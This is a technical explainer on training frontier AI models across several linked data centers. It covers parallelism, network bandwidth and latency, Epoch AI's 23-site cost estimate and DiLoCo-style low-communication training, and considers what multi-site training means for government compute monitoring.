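# Training Frontier AI Models Across Several Data Centers, and What It Means for Monitoring

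## What ties a training run to one place

Training a large AI model takes one continuous computation, called a training run, on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results at least every few seconds, so developers have traditionally put them in one building, where the cables are short. Some developers of the most capable ("frontier") models now spread a single run over several buildings, campuses or regions connected by optical fiber. This is called multi-site training, or "scale-across" in the industry. Electricity is much of the reason for it. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper from Meta and Harvard, states that power demand and grid limits keep any single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips working in step.

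Much of the thinking about how governments could monitor frontier AI assumes that the chips training a large model sit together in one conspicuous place. Whether they need to be together depends on what data they send each other and how often.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the arithmetic that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training improves the weights in small steps. Llama 3.1 405B is an old model by now, but it is a useful example because Meta published the details of its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and developers of newer frontier models rarely publish theirs. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips in one building.

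Each step began with a batch of about 16 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The model processed the batch through its 126 layers, each passing an array of intermediate numbers, called activations, to the next, and produced predictions at the end. The software measured how wrong the predictions were, then worked backward through the layers to calculate the gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to adjust each of the 405 billion weights to reduce the error.

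Meta divided the chips into 128 groups, and each group ran its own copy of the model on its own share of each batch of text. This produced 128 different gradients. If each group had applied only its own gradient, the copies would have drifted apart, so the groups first combined the gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which leaves every participant with the same total. In a common version, the participants form a ring. Each one cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. A second lap distributes the finished sums to everyone. With n participants, each one sends 2(n−1)/n times the size of the gradient, according to Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, which is less than twice its size for any n. Every copy then applied the same update, and the next batch began.

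Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for one Llama batch. Meta's chips each sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, so a step took about six seconds. The gradient, at four bytes per weight, filled 1.6 terabytes. The copies of the model had to combine their gradients every six seconds, on the order of a million times. Whenever the exchange took longer than the computation it could overlap with, thousands of expensive chips sat idle.

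All this describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterward, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and updates to the model make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which can be done with far fewer exchanges of data between chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

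Meta's 128 groups each ran a copy of the model on different data, which is called data parallelism. The groups exchange a large volume of gradients, but only once per step, and most of the exchange can happen in the background. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so the chips can send that layer's gradient while they compute the others.

One copy of Llama was far too big for one chip. Xu and colleagues estimate that the weights, gradients and optimizer's working numbers would fill the memory of at least 102 H100s. Meta used 128 chips per copy and divided the model among them in two further ways.

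Pipeline parallelism gives different groups of chips different layers. Llama had 16 of these groups, or stages, with about eight layers each. The text goes through in small portions to keep every stage busy, and each stage sends its activations only to the next one. But a stage can't start on a portion until it arrives, so delays leave chips idle for periods that engineers call bubbles.

Tensor parallelism goes further and splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. Eight chips in one server each computed a slice, and they had to merge their slices before the work could continue. Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, count four such merges per layer in the forward pass and a similar number in the backward pass. Over 126 layers that makes about a thousand merges for every portion of text, and the chips can do nothing useful during each merge.

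Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts"). The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 experts. If the experts sit on different chips, each of these layers has to send tokens to their experts and bring the results back, and the amount of data varies with the text. DeepSeek reported that this communication alone took about as much time as the computing, according to UW PLSE's *Parallelism in ML Training* (2026).

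Tensor and expert parallelism need fast communication most, pipeline parallelism comes next, and data parallelism needs it least. Xu and colleagues give illustrative figures for the first three. Merging tensor slices for 8,192 tokens of Llama within one to two milliseconds requires 235 to 470 gigabytes per second per chip. Passing the same tokens across a pipeline boundary in the same time requires 134 to 268. An expert exchange in a model like DeepSeek-V3 requires 117 to 235 to finish within half a millisecond to one millisecond. The pipeline and expert ranges overlap, but expert exchanges happen more often, recurring layer after layer, while a portion of text crosses a pipeline boundary once per stage.

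Li and colleagues describe how Meta's engineers arranged their multi-building runs accordingly, keeping tensor and expert parallelism inside one zone of a building, running pipeline parallelism between zones, and using only data parallelism between buildings. The order of the last two is not settled. Earlier researchers, at Microsoft and in universities, preferred to put the pipeline on the long links. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism does better there for ordinary "dense" models, but that the pipeline becomes the better choice as the number of experts grows, because the copies of the model have to synchronize the gradients of every expert even though each token uses only a few.

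### Bandwidth and latency

Two different things can make an exchange slow. Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to get through, however small the message. Xu and colleagues combine them in a simple approximation:

time ≈ (number of rounds × latency per round) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

Suppose two sites each held half the copies of Llama. At every step, each site would have to send the other one gradient, which is 1.6 terabytes of data. This would take 22 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection, while the computing for the step takes six seconds. Over a dedicated fiber route carrying 100 terabits per second, it would take 0.13 seconds. Bandwidth is mostly a question of money, because a company that wants more can lay more fiber.

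The speed of light sets a minimum delay for communication between data centers. Signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of light's speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 kilometers per second, so they take at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers. Actual delays are longer because real routes bend and pass through equipment. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometers apart. The minimum for that distance would be 10 milliseconds.

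Twenty-one milliseconds adds little to a six-second step, so the gradient exchange can run between data centers. Tensor parallelism has to stay within one, because a thousand merges at 5 milliseconds each would mean five seconds of waiting for one small portion of text, when the whole batch should take six.

Gherghescu and colleagues calculated the effect of distance in a more extreme case, a model of about 100 trillion parameters with half its chips on each coast of the United States and a 60-millisecond round trip between them. The backward pass takes 264 milliseconds per layer. If each chip has at least 20 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity, data can cross the country while the chips are computing, so the delay does not slow training. This assumes that the network never loses data. A single retransmission adds another 60 milliseconds, which may leave the chips waiting, especially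 in a mixture-of-experts model, where the backward pass provides only 90 milliseconds of computing to overlap with communication.

### How far apart the sites can be

"Multi-site" can describe very different distances. The delays below count only the time light takes to travel through fiber. The bandwidth figures for the two middle rows come from Li and colleagues, who express them as oversubscription ratios. A ratio of 1:8 means the chips on one side could together send data eight times as fast as the link can carry it.

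| Arrangement | Distance | One-way delay | Bandwidth between locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | Under about 10 km | Under 50 microseconds | Close to that of the building's own network |
| Campuses in one region | Tens of km, up to about 100 | Up to 0.5 milliseconds | Oversubscribed 1:3 to 1:8 |
| Separate regions | Hundreds or thousands of km | 1 to 20 milliseconds or so | Oversubscribed beyond 1:8 |
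| Volunteers on the public internet | Anywhere | Depends on the route | About 60 megabits per second upward from a home |

The first row is strictly one site, a campus of adjacent buildings with a shared power supply. What counts as one site has no exact boundary. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, uses 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb and also looks for a shared owner or operator. Its entry for Meta's Prometheus covers tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings along the full length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

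The last row differs in ownership as well as distance. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies runs by the number of locations and parties. It calls a run "distributed" if one party controls many locations (its example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and "decentralised" if many parties contribute (INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model). At 60 megabits per second, one Llama gradient would take two and a half days to upload, so volunteer projects rely on methods that merge weights only occasionally. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such projects are unlikely to gather the computing power needed to train a frontier model this decade. For frontier models, the relevant case is companies linking sites they own or rent.

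### Megawatts and chips

The industry measures these sites by electric power, which is easier to find out than the number of chips. The figure may cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or the whole facility, including cooling and power losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else.

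An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts. A gigawatt can power about 370,000 of these chips along with their servers, networks and cooling, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which analyzes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run.

Chips differ in computing capacity, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's database lists the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or close to 1,200 per megawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about the same ratio. Amazon's New Carlisle site has only about 800 per megawatt, presumably because Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips.

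At 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a mid-sized site (about 100 to 800 megawatts) would hold between 120,000 and a million. Even the low end is seven times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The ratio also keeps changing. NVIDIA already sells the next generation, Vera Rubin, and advertises that it can train with a quarter as many chips, so a power figure is a poor guide to computing capacity unless one also knows how old the chips are.

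### Why monitoring proposals start from the site

Facility-level monitoring means finding, measuring or inspecting AI computing one site at a time. This approach makes sense if engineering constraints keep a frontier training run in one place, because the site then has to be enormous, which makes it hard to hide.

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because of the heat they produce. A modern AI rack uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and all of that becomes heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows rows of cooling equipment around the Abilene buildings, plainly visible from a satellite. An analyst can estimate the site's power from its cooling and the number of chips from its power, and so estimate the largest training run the site could support. Inspectors also learn where to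 go. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* calls tracking multi-gigawatt sites straightforward, which seems right for the buildings themselves.

Locating a data center is a less reliable way to determine what happens inside it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are rented to remote users, so a location doesn't establish who is using the chips. It does indicate capacity, which is an upper limit on what someone could train there.

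Multi-site training threatens that limit. Ten linked sites of 100 megawatts each would hold about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2, yet no individual site would look remarkable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that such runs would be harder to detect and shut down. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. That may well be true, but governments would then be monitoring owners instead of sites.

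How much a government should worry therefore depends on whether developers can split a frontier run across distant sites without wasting much of their chips' time, whether they will do so when one big campus is simpler to run, and what a monitor who counts computing site by site could no longer see if they did.

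## The network that a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites would need

In 2025 Epoch AI worked out what it would take to train one model on 10 gigawatts of chips spread across the eastern United States. It estimated that waiting for the network would add at most five days to a 100-day run, and that the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI calculated these figures from chip specifications, list prices and an extrapolation from small experiments. Most of the arithmetic holds up. The cost estimate is too low, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The batch size is a guess, and a wrong guess could change the results a great deal.

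### The sites and the model

Epoch AI began with gas power plants that stand idle much of the time. It took each plant's capacity, subtracted its average output in 2024, and picked 23 plants between Illinois, New Jersey and Georgia with 307 to 779 megawatts to spare. Together they have 10,031. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates about 2% of what it could in a year, because it runs only when demand peaks. A yearly average flatters a plant like that, since the grid needs it in exactly the hours when power is short. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available and uses them as a stand-in for places where the grid has room. (Two pairs of the plants, one in Georgia and one in New Jersey, are within about a kilometer of each other. By Epoch AI's own 10-kilometer rule of thumb, an outside observer would count 21 sites, the largest of nearly 900 megawatts.)

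Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million chips. At 30% of their rated speed, which is typical of past training runs, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI imagined using this compute to train a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for any given token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations.

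*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's hypothetical model is 45 times as large and is trained on 60 times as many tokens. Epoch AI assumed the run would be all pretraining because that is the hardest case. A real run of this size would probably spend much of its computing on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication.

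### How long a step lasts

The sites would use data parallelism, each processing a share of every batch in proportion to its power. With a bigger batch, the sites compute for longer between exchanges, so network speed matters less. But a gradient only estimates the best direction in which to adjust the weights, and beyond a certain batch size, more text barely improves the estimate.

That point is called the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it through the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality:

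tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

With very small batches, the run needs only slightly more than the minimum number of tokens. At the critical batch size it needs twice the minimum, and beyond that the number of tokens rises steeply while the number of steps hardly falls.

Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 small models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Their fitted formula is 0.0471 × D^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, where D is the number of training tokens. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, it gives about 552,000 sequences, or 1.1 billion tokens.

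Training on two thousand trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million updates. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each update can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI rounded this to five seconds and allotted 5% of that, or 250 milliseconds, to the exchange between sites.

### How long the exchange takes

The sites would form a ring on 4,800 kilometers of fiber and combine their gradients with a two-way version of the ring all-reduce. Partial sums for each piece of the gradient travel from both sides toward one site, and the finished total travels back out. Each link must carry slightly less than one full gradient in each direction, and the data travel a distance equal to one lap of the ring.

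Light in fiber takes 24 milliseconds to complete the lap, and switching at the 23 sites adds less than 1 millisecond. The gradient is 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Sending it over links of 6 petabits per second takes 192 milliseconds. The total is about 216 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 220.

Distance accounts for only a ninth of that time, or 24 milliseconds. A circuit drawn in straight lines through the plants' coordinates is roughly 4,000 kilometers long, so Epoch AI's estimate leaves some room for bends, but real routes can add more delay. NVIDIA measured a delay between Chicago and Ashburn that was about twice the ideal. Doubling the 24 milliseconds would bring the exchange to 240 milliseconds, just inside the target.

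The other 192 milliseconds depend on bandwidth. Each link would need 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The servers could handle this traffic. Epoch AI calculates that even the smallest site's racks have network ports totaling 44 petabits per second, while its two links to neighboring sites need a total of 12.

### Which inputs matter

The table changes one or two of Epoch AI's inputs at a time. The last column shows how much longer the run would take if the chips sat idle during the exchange.

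| Case | Computing per step | Exchange per step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5% |
| Ring twice as long | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5% |
| Model one-tenth the size, same chips | 0.48 s | 0.04 s | 9% |
| Model one-tenth the size, one-tenth of the chips | 4.8 s | 0.04 s | 1% |
| Same active parameters, but as sparse as DeepSeek's model | 4.8 s | 0.37 s | 8% |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1.2 s | 25% |
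| Links of a single fiber pair (51.2 terabits per second) | 4.8 s | 22.5 s | 470% |
| Batches of 100 million tokens | 0.44 s | 0.22 s | 50% |

Shrinking the model doesn't reduce the demands on the network unless the number of chips shrinks too. A model a tenth the size has a tenth as much gradient data to send, but the same chips finish each step ten times sooner, and the travel time between sites doesn't change. With a tenth as many chips as well, a one-gigawatt run of this kind could use links with a tenth of the bandwidth.

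Sparsity makes multi-site training harder because it enlarges the gradient without adding computation. Epoch AI assumed 18 total parameters for each active one, based on an earlier DeepSeek model. The ratio in *DeepSeek-V4* is about 33.

The inputs that can sink the plan are bandwidth and batch size. A company can buy bandwidth.

### What the network would cost

One fiber pair carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) gives the same figure for the links between its AI data centers. Six petabits per second therefore takes about 120 pairs. Burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the 120 fiber pairs inside it add only $6,700 per kilometer. Over 4,800 kilometers, that comes to $290 million, nearly all of it for digging. Epoch AI then adds about 240 switches per site at roughly $20,000 each, or $120 million, for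 a total of $410 million.

It compares this with $90 billion to build the data centers, at "about $12mn per megawatt of IT capacity." The 10 gigawatts are facility power, so the IT power is lower. Dividing by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.35 gives 7.4 gigawatts (the footnote has 7.7, a small slip), which would cost about $89 billion, in line with the $90 billion figure. The network would add about half a percent to that, and the racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

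However, the $410 million is too low because it leaves out amplifiers. Epoch AI estimated that these would add $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million in total. According to the trade magazine Optical Connections (2026), signals need amplifying every 60 to 100 kilometers, and today's amplifier modules serve a single fiber pair or direction. The network would therefore need thousands of amplifiers, and $4.8 million would cover less than $1,000 for each, including huts and power supply. Epoch AI's estimate looks like the price for one fiber pair, and at that rate 120 pairs would cost roughly $300 million to $600 million.

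Transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, are not included. Each link needs 7,500 at each end, so the ring's 23 links need 345,000. In 2024, Gherghescu and colleagues put the price of an ordinary 400-gigabit transceiver for use inside a data center at $1,000. At that price per gigabit, the ring's transceivers would cost $690 million, and long-distance ones cost more.

A more realistic total is therefore at least $1.5 billion, three or four times Epoch AI's figure. The higher figure hardly changes the conclusion, because the data centers themselves cost far more. Epoch AI's database now lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta at $24.1 billion, including chips, for 636 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, 7.4 gigawatts would cost about $280 billion, and even a $10 billion network would add less than 4% to that.

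Delivery times may be a bigger problem than price. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm, reports that components of the equipment used on these long fiber routes take 12 to 18 months to arrive and are sometimes unavailable. Getting permits to dig across a dozen states would also take time.

### Whether batches can be that large

The 1.1-billion-token figure is the weakest in the calculation. The largest dataset in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments had 549 billion tokens, and they tried only one batch size on it. Epoch AI extrapolated their curve to a dataset 3,600 times as large. Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support for the curve. In 2024, they found nearly the same exponent with a different setup, and their formula gives 1.8 billion tokens when converted to the same definition.

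Current practice also fits the curve, at the batch sizes tried so far. For 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 170 million tokens, and DeepSeek's largest batch was below that, at 94.4 million. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) tested batches of up to 100 million tokens on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Results held up with two newer optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) but got worse with AdamW, which Bergsma and colleagues used. Mixture-of-experts models should tolerate large batches better than most, because each expert processes only a small part of the batch. So batches of 100 million tokens can work, but Epoch AI's plan needs batches eleven times that size.

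Researchers disagree about what happens at larger scales. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size at different points in the training of two small models. It rose quickly at first, then leveled off at about 17 million tokens. The results don't establish whether this fits the square-root rule. If 17 million tokens were a hard ceiling, the 23 sites would spend three times as long exchanging gradients as computing them. DeepSeek's batches make such a low ceiling unlikely for today's models, but a higher one is possible.

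*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrary result for a now common training schedule that keeps the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, constant for most of the run. Late in training, larger batches needed fewer tokens than smaller ones, which contradicts the standard formula. That would help distant sites train together, but the evidence comes from models of up to a billion parameters and batches of up to 7.5 million tokens.

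Even if the extrapolation is right, the large batch means the model needs more tokens, and Epoch AI's five-day figure leaves out the time to process them. Suppose the minimum is 2,000 trillion tokens. At the critical batch size the model would need 4,000 trillion, and the run would take about 209 days. With batches a fifth as large, it would need only 2,400 trillion. The exchange would then add 22% to the time for each step, but the run would finish in about 147 days, so a sensible developer would choose the smaller batch. A single campus with a much faster network could use the same batch size and finish in about 120 days, so in this example the distance between sites adds nearly a month.

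Using a single campus wouldn't entirely avoid the batch problem. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that moving data limits training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ operations unless batches grow aggressively. The 10-gigawatt run is past that limit wherever the chips are, and Epoch AI's plan assumes that training runs efficiently within each site.

### Sending while computing

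Epoch AI pessimistically assumed that chips sit idle during the whole exchange. They can send much of the gradient during the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of a step, or 3.2 seconds here. That seems to be plenty of time for a 0.22-second exchange.

The usable window is shorter than that, because chips often process their share of a batch in several portions and add up the gradients, and the sums become final only during the last portion's backward pass. With ten equal portions, the window would be 0.32 seconds. That is still long enough, and overlap would recover most of the month lost in the example above.

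Lost data could use up the margin. Epoch AI expects about one corrupted packet per exchange on a typical path around the ring, which would add about a millisecond because each link would resend its own losses. Gherghescu and colleagues are more worried about the software that controls the flow of data, because TCP, the internet's standard protocol, keeps adjusting how much it sends and loses packets in the process. They want a new protocol for these long links, with capacity reserved in advance. Experiments are needed to measure how much time real systems lose over long fiber.

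### Failures at 23 sites

In synchronous training, one missing site stops all the others. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that the Atlanta site has a target of 99.99% availability. If each of the 23 sites met that target and failures were independent, all of them would be up 99.8% of the time, and a 100-day run would lose between five and six hours. At 99.9% each, it would lose more than two days, plus the time to restart after each interruption.

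Planned power cuts could delay training more than the network does. Epoch AI cites research that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. If the 23 sites did this at different times, at least one would be short of power for nearly 6% of the year. In practice, a heat wave would hit many sites at once, so the total time would be shorter.

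The run could continue without the missing site, since an average site holds only about 4% of the chips and the others could divide up its share of the batch. If one cable in the ring is cut, the sites form a line. Each remaining link still has to carry only one full gradient in each direction, so the exchange takes about as long as before. A second cut elsewhere would split the run in two. Recovering from a lost site or cable requires software that detects the failure and regroups the sites within seconds, because 3.7 million chips sit idle until it does. Meta's design has backup fiber paths that take over automatically, while Epoch AI budgeted for only one path.

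### What companies have built so far

Companies can evidently order links with the 6-petabit capacity that Epoch AI calculated. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of data center regions. RCR Wireless News' *AI drives new demands on optical networks, Ciena says* (2026) reports that cloud companies are installing routes with up to hundreds of fiber pairs. Helen Xenos of Ciena, which makes optical equipment, has presented one such network with 64 channels per pair, the number Epoch AI assumed.

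Links this wide are untested at the lengths Epoch AI's ring would need. Meta doesn't give the distances for its widest links, but in late 2025 it wrote that the first ones needed no amplifiers along the route. Amplifiers become necessary beyond about 150 kilometers, and Meta was glad to avoid them because amplifying so many fiber pairs would take large buildings with their own construction schedules and permits. Epoch AI's ring would need 50 to 80 of these buildings.

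The ring would also need about 700,000 miles of fiber, counting each strand separately, as the industry usually does. By comparison, Microsoft installed more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in one year, according to Converge Digest.

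## Experiments with sites that synchronize rarely

Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites needs enormous links because the sites combine their gradients at every step. Far smaller links would be enough if each site trained alone for dozens or hundreds of steps before merging its work with the others. But the copies of the model would drift apart between merges, and the merged model may be worse than if the sites had synchronized at every step. Since 2023 researchers, many of them at Google, have measured how much worse. With two to eight copies and models of a few billion parameters, the loss in quality is small and sometimes undetectable, but frontier models are more than a hundred times larger.

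### One round of DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most of this work builds on. The name is short for "distributed low-communication" training.

At the start of a round, every site has the same weights, θ. Each site then trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. These "inner" steps are ordinary training, and the chips inside a site still exchange gradients at every one of them. Site m finishes with weights θₘ. The sites subtract their final weights from the ones they started with, and average the differences over all M sites:

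Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The average, Δ, is the "outer gradient". A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses it to update the shared weights, and the next round begins. The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ, which sets every weight to the average of the sites' values. Douillard and colleagues found that simple updates of this kind performed poorly. Nesterov momentum worked best. It keeps a running total, v, of past outer gradients, and pushes the weights further in directions that keep recurring:

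v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier updates carries over (0.9 is typical) and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradient is 0.08, and plain averaging would give 0.92. If v was 0.05 from earlier rounds and η is 0.6, the new value is about 0.88, lower than either site reached alone.

*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) notes that each merger moves as much data as one step of ordinary data-parallel training. The whole saving therefore comes from merging less often. Llama 3.1 took six seconds per step, and two sites would need 22 minutes to swap a gradient over a 10-gigabit business connection. With H = 500, they would compute for 50 minutes between exchanges, so the exchanges would take up about 30% of the total time instead of nearly all of it.

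Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight workers that merged every 500 steps. Their main model, which had only 150 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 15.02 on web text it had not seen. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) Data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. This comparison may favor DiLoCo, because the team tuned DiLoCo's outer optimizer but not the ordinary training settings, even for a baseline with batches eight times the usual size. Another baseline, which used the same computing to take eight times as many small steps in sequence, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

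Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made the model somewhat worse, raising perplexity by 2.9%. Results were about the same whether the workers trained on random samples of the text or each on a different kind of text, so the method would suit a developer whose data can't easily move between sites.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent but not the peak, because the sites all send the entire model at once and then leave the link idle until the next merge. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and merging them on a staggered schedule. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the merged version a few steps later. They also compress what they send to 4 bits per number. Epoch AI puts the combined saving at a factor of 100 compared with plain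 data parallelism.

Training during the transfer is delicate because a merged fragment is out of date by the time it arrives. The Streaming DiLoCo researchers recommend a delay of at most five steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters with the delay but without the fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with mergers every 100 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The researchers had checked the details with the method's inventors, who had not released their code, so a simple misreading seems unlikely. They concluded that merging in fragments is crucial for stable training. If so, parts of the method depend on each other in ways that aren't obvious from the formulas, and changing one of them for a much larger model is risky.

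### What each extra site costs

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) compares DiLoCo with data parallelism across seven model sizes, with both methods tuned for each size. DiLoCo merged its copies of the model every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) for three of the sizes. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

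| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to these results and predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would outperform data parallelism above several billion parameters. They then confirmed this by training models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

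The first column shows DiLoCo with one copy of the model. With nothing to merge, it amounts to ordinary training plus an extra momentum update every 30 steps, yet it beat data parallelism at every model size. Some of DiLoCo's advantage therefore comes from the extra update, which a developer with a single campus could also use. Compared with one copy trained with the same extra update, two copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model did 0.3% worse and eight copies did 1.5% worse.

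Even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computing. In this study, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much computing and reduced the loss by only 5.4%. At that rate, making up 1.5% takes almost 40% more computing. Epoch AI reads the study as showing a somewhat larger penalty, with going from one node to eight equivalent to dividing the computing by 1.5. It extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing as a centralized run.

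The same rule gives a factor of 1.8 for 23 sites, which would add more than 80 days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI expected its fiber network to add at most five. Even if the true penalty is a quarter of what the rule gives, a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers should pay for the fiber. Rare synchronization makes more sense for a developer that can't get the fiber in time, or at all.

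The 2023 experiments also suggest that adding sites has diminishing returns. Douillard and colleagues tried up to 64 workers, each taking the same number of steps. Going from 8 workers to 64 therefore took eight times as much data and computing, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

However, Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates much larger batches than data parallelism does. Each site takes its own steps with its own part of the batch, so no single update has to average over all of it. This tolerance could make it easier to meet the hardest assumption in Epoch AI's plan, a batch of 1.1 billion tokens.

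### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the versions described so far, the sites wait for each other at every merger, so one broken site can hold up all the rest. Google's newest version, which it announced in April 2026, removes the wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how it works.

The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model at its own pace. A separate program, the syncer, stores the shared weights and does the merging. It runs on ordinary processors because merging takes little computation compared with training. In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the system merged one at each step, so each fragment was merged once every 24 steps.

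After each step, a learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update to each fragment. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum at one. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that are ready, computes an outer gradient, updates the shared fragment, and sends it to every learner. A learner that has stalled misses that update and catches up later. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the weights and optimizer state of a healthy learner before rejoining.

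A quorum of one has an obvious weakness, which is that the syncer may keep merging the work of a single learner. It therefore waits a little longer for others, in what Google calls a grace window. The wait has to fit into time that the system has to spare:

spare time = (steps allowed for a merger × time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge)

Google allowed two steps, which is ten seconds if each step takes five. If reaching the quorum takes one second and merging takes four, the syncer has five seconds to spare. It uses somewhat less than that, and no learner stops training in the meantime.

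The syncer also has to decide how much each learner's work should count. It uses this formula:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a healthy learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each. A slower learner takes 12 steps of the same size and gets half the healthy learner's weight. A third learner has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each. It processes 12 million tokens, the same as the slower learner, but gets only a quarter of the healthy learner's weight because updates from smaller batches are less reliable.

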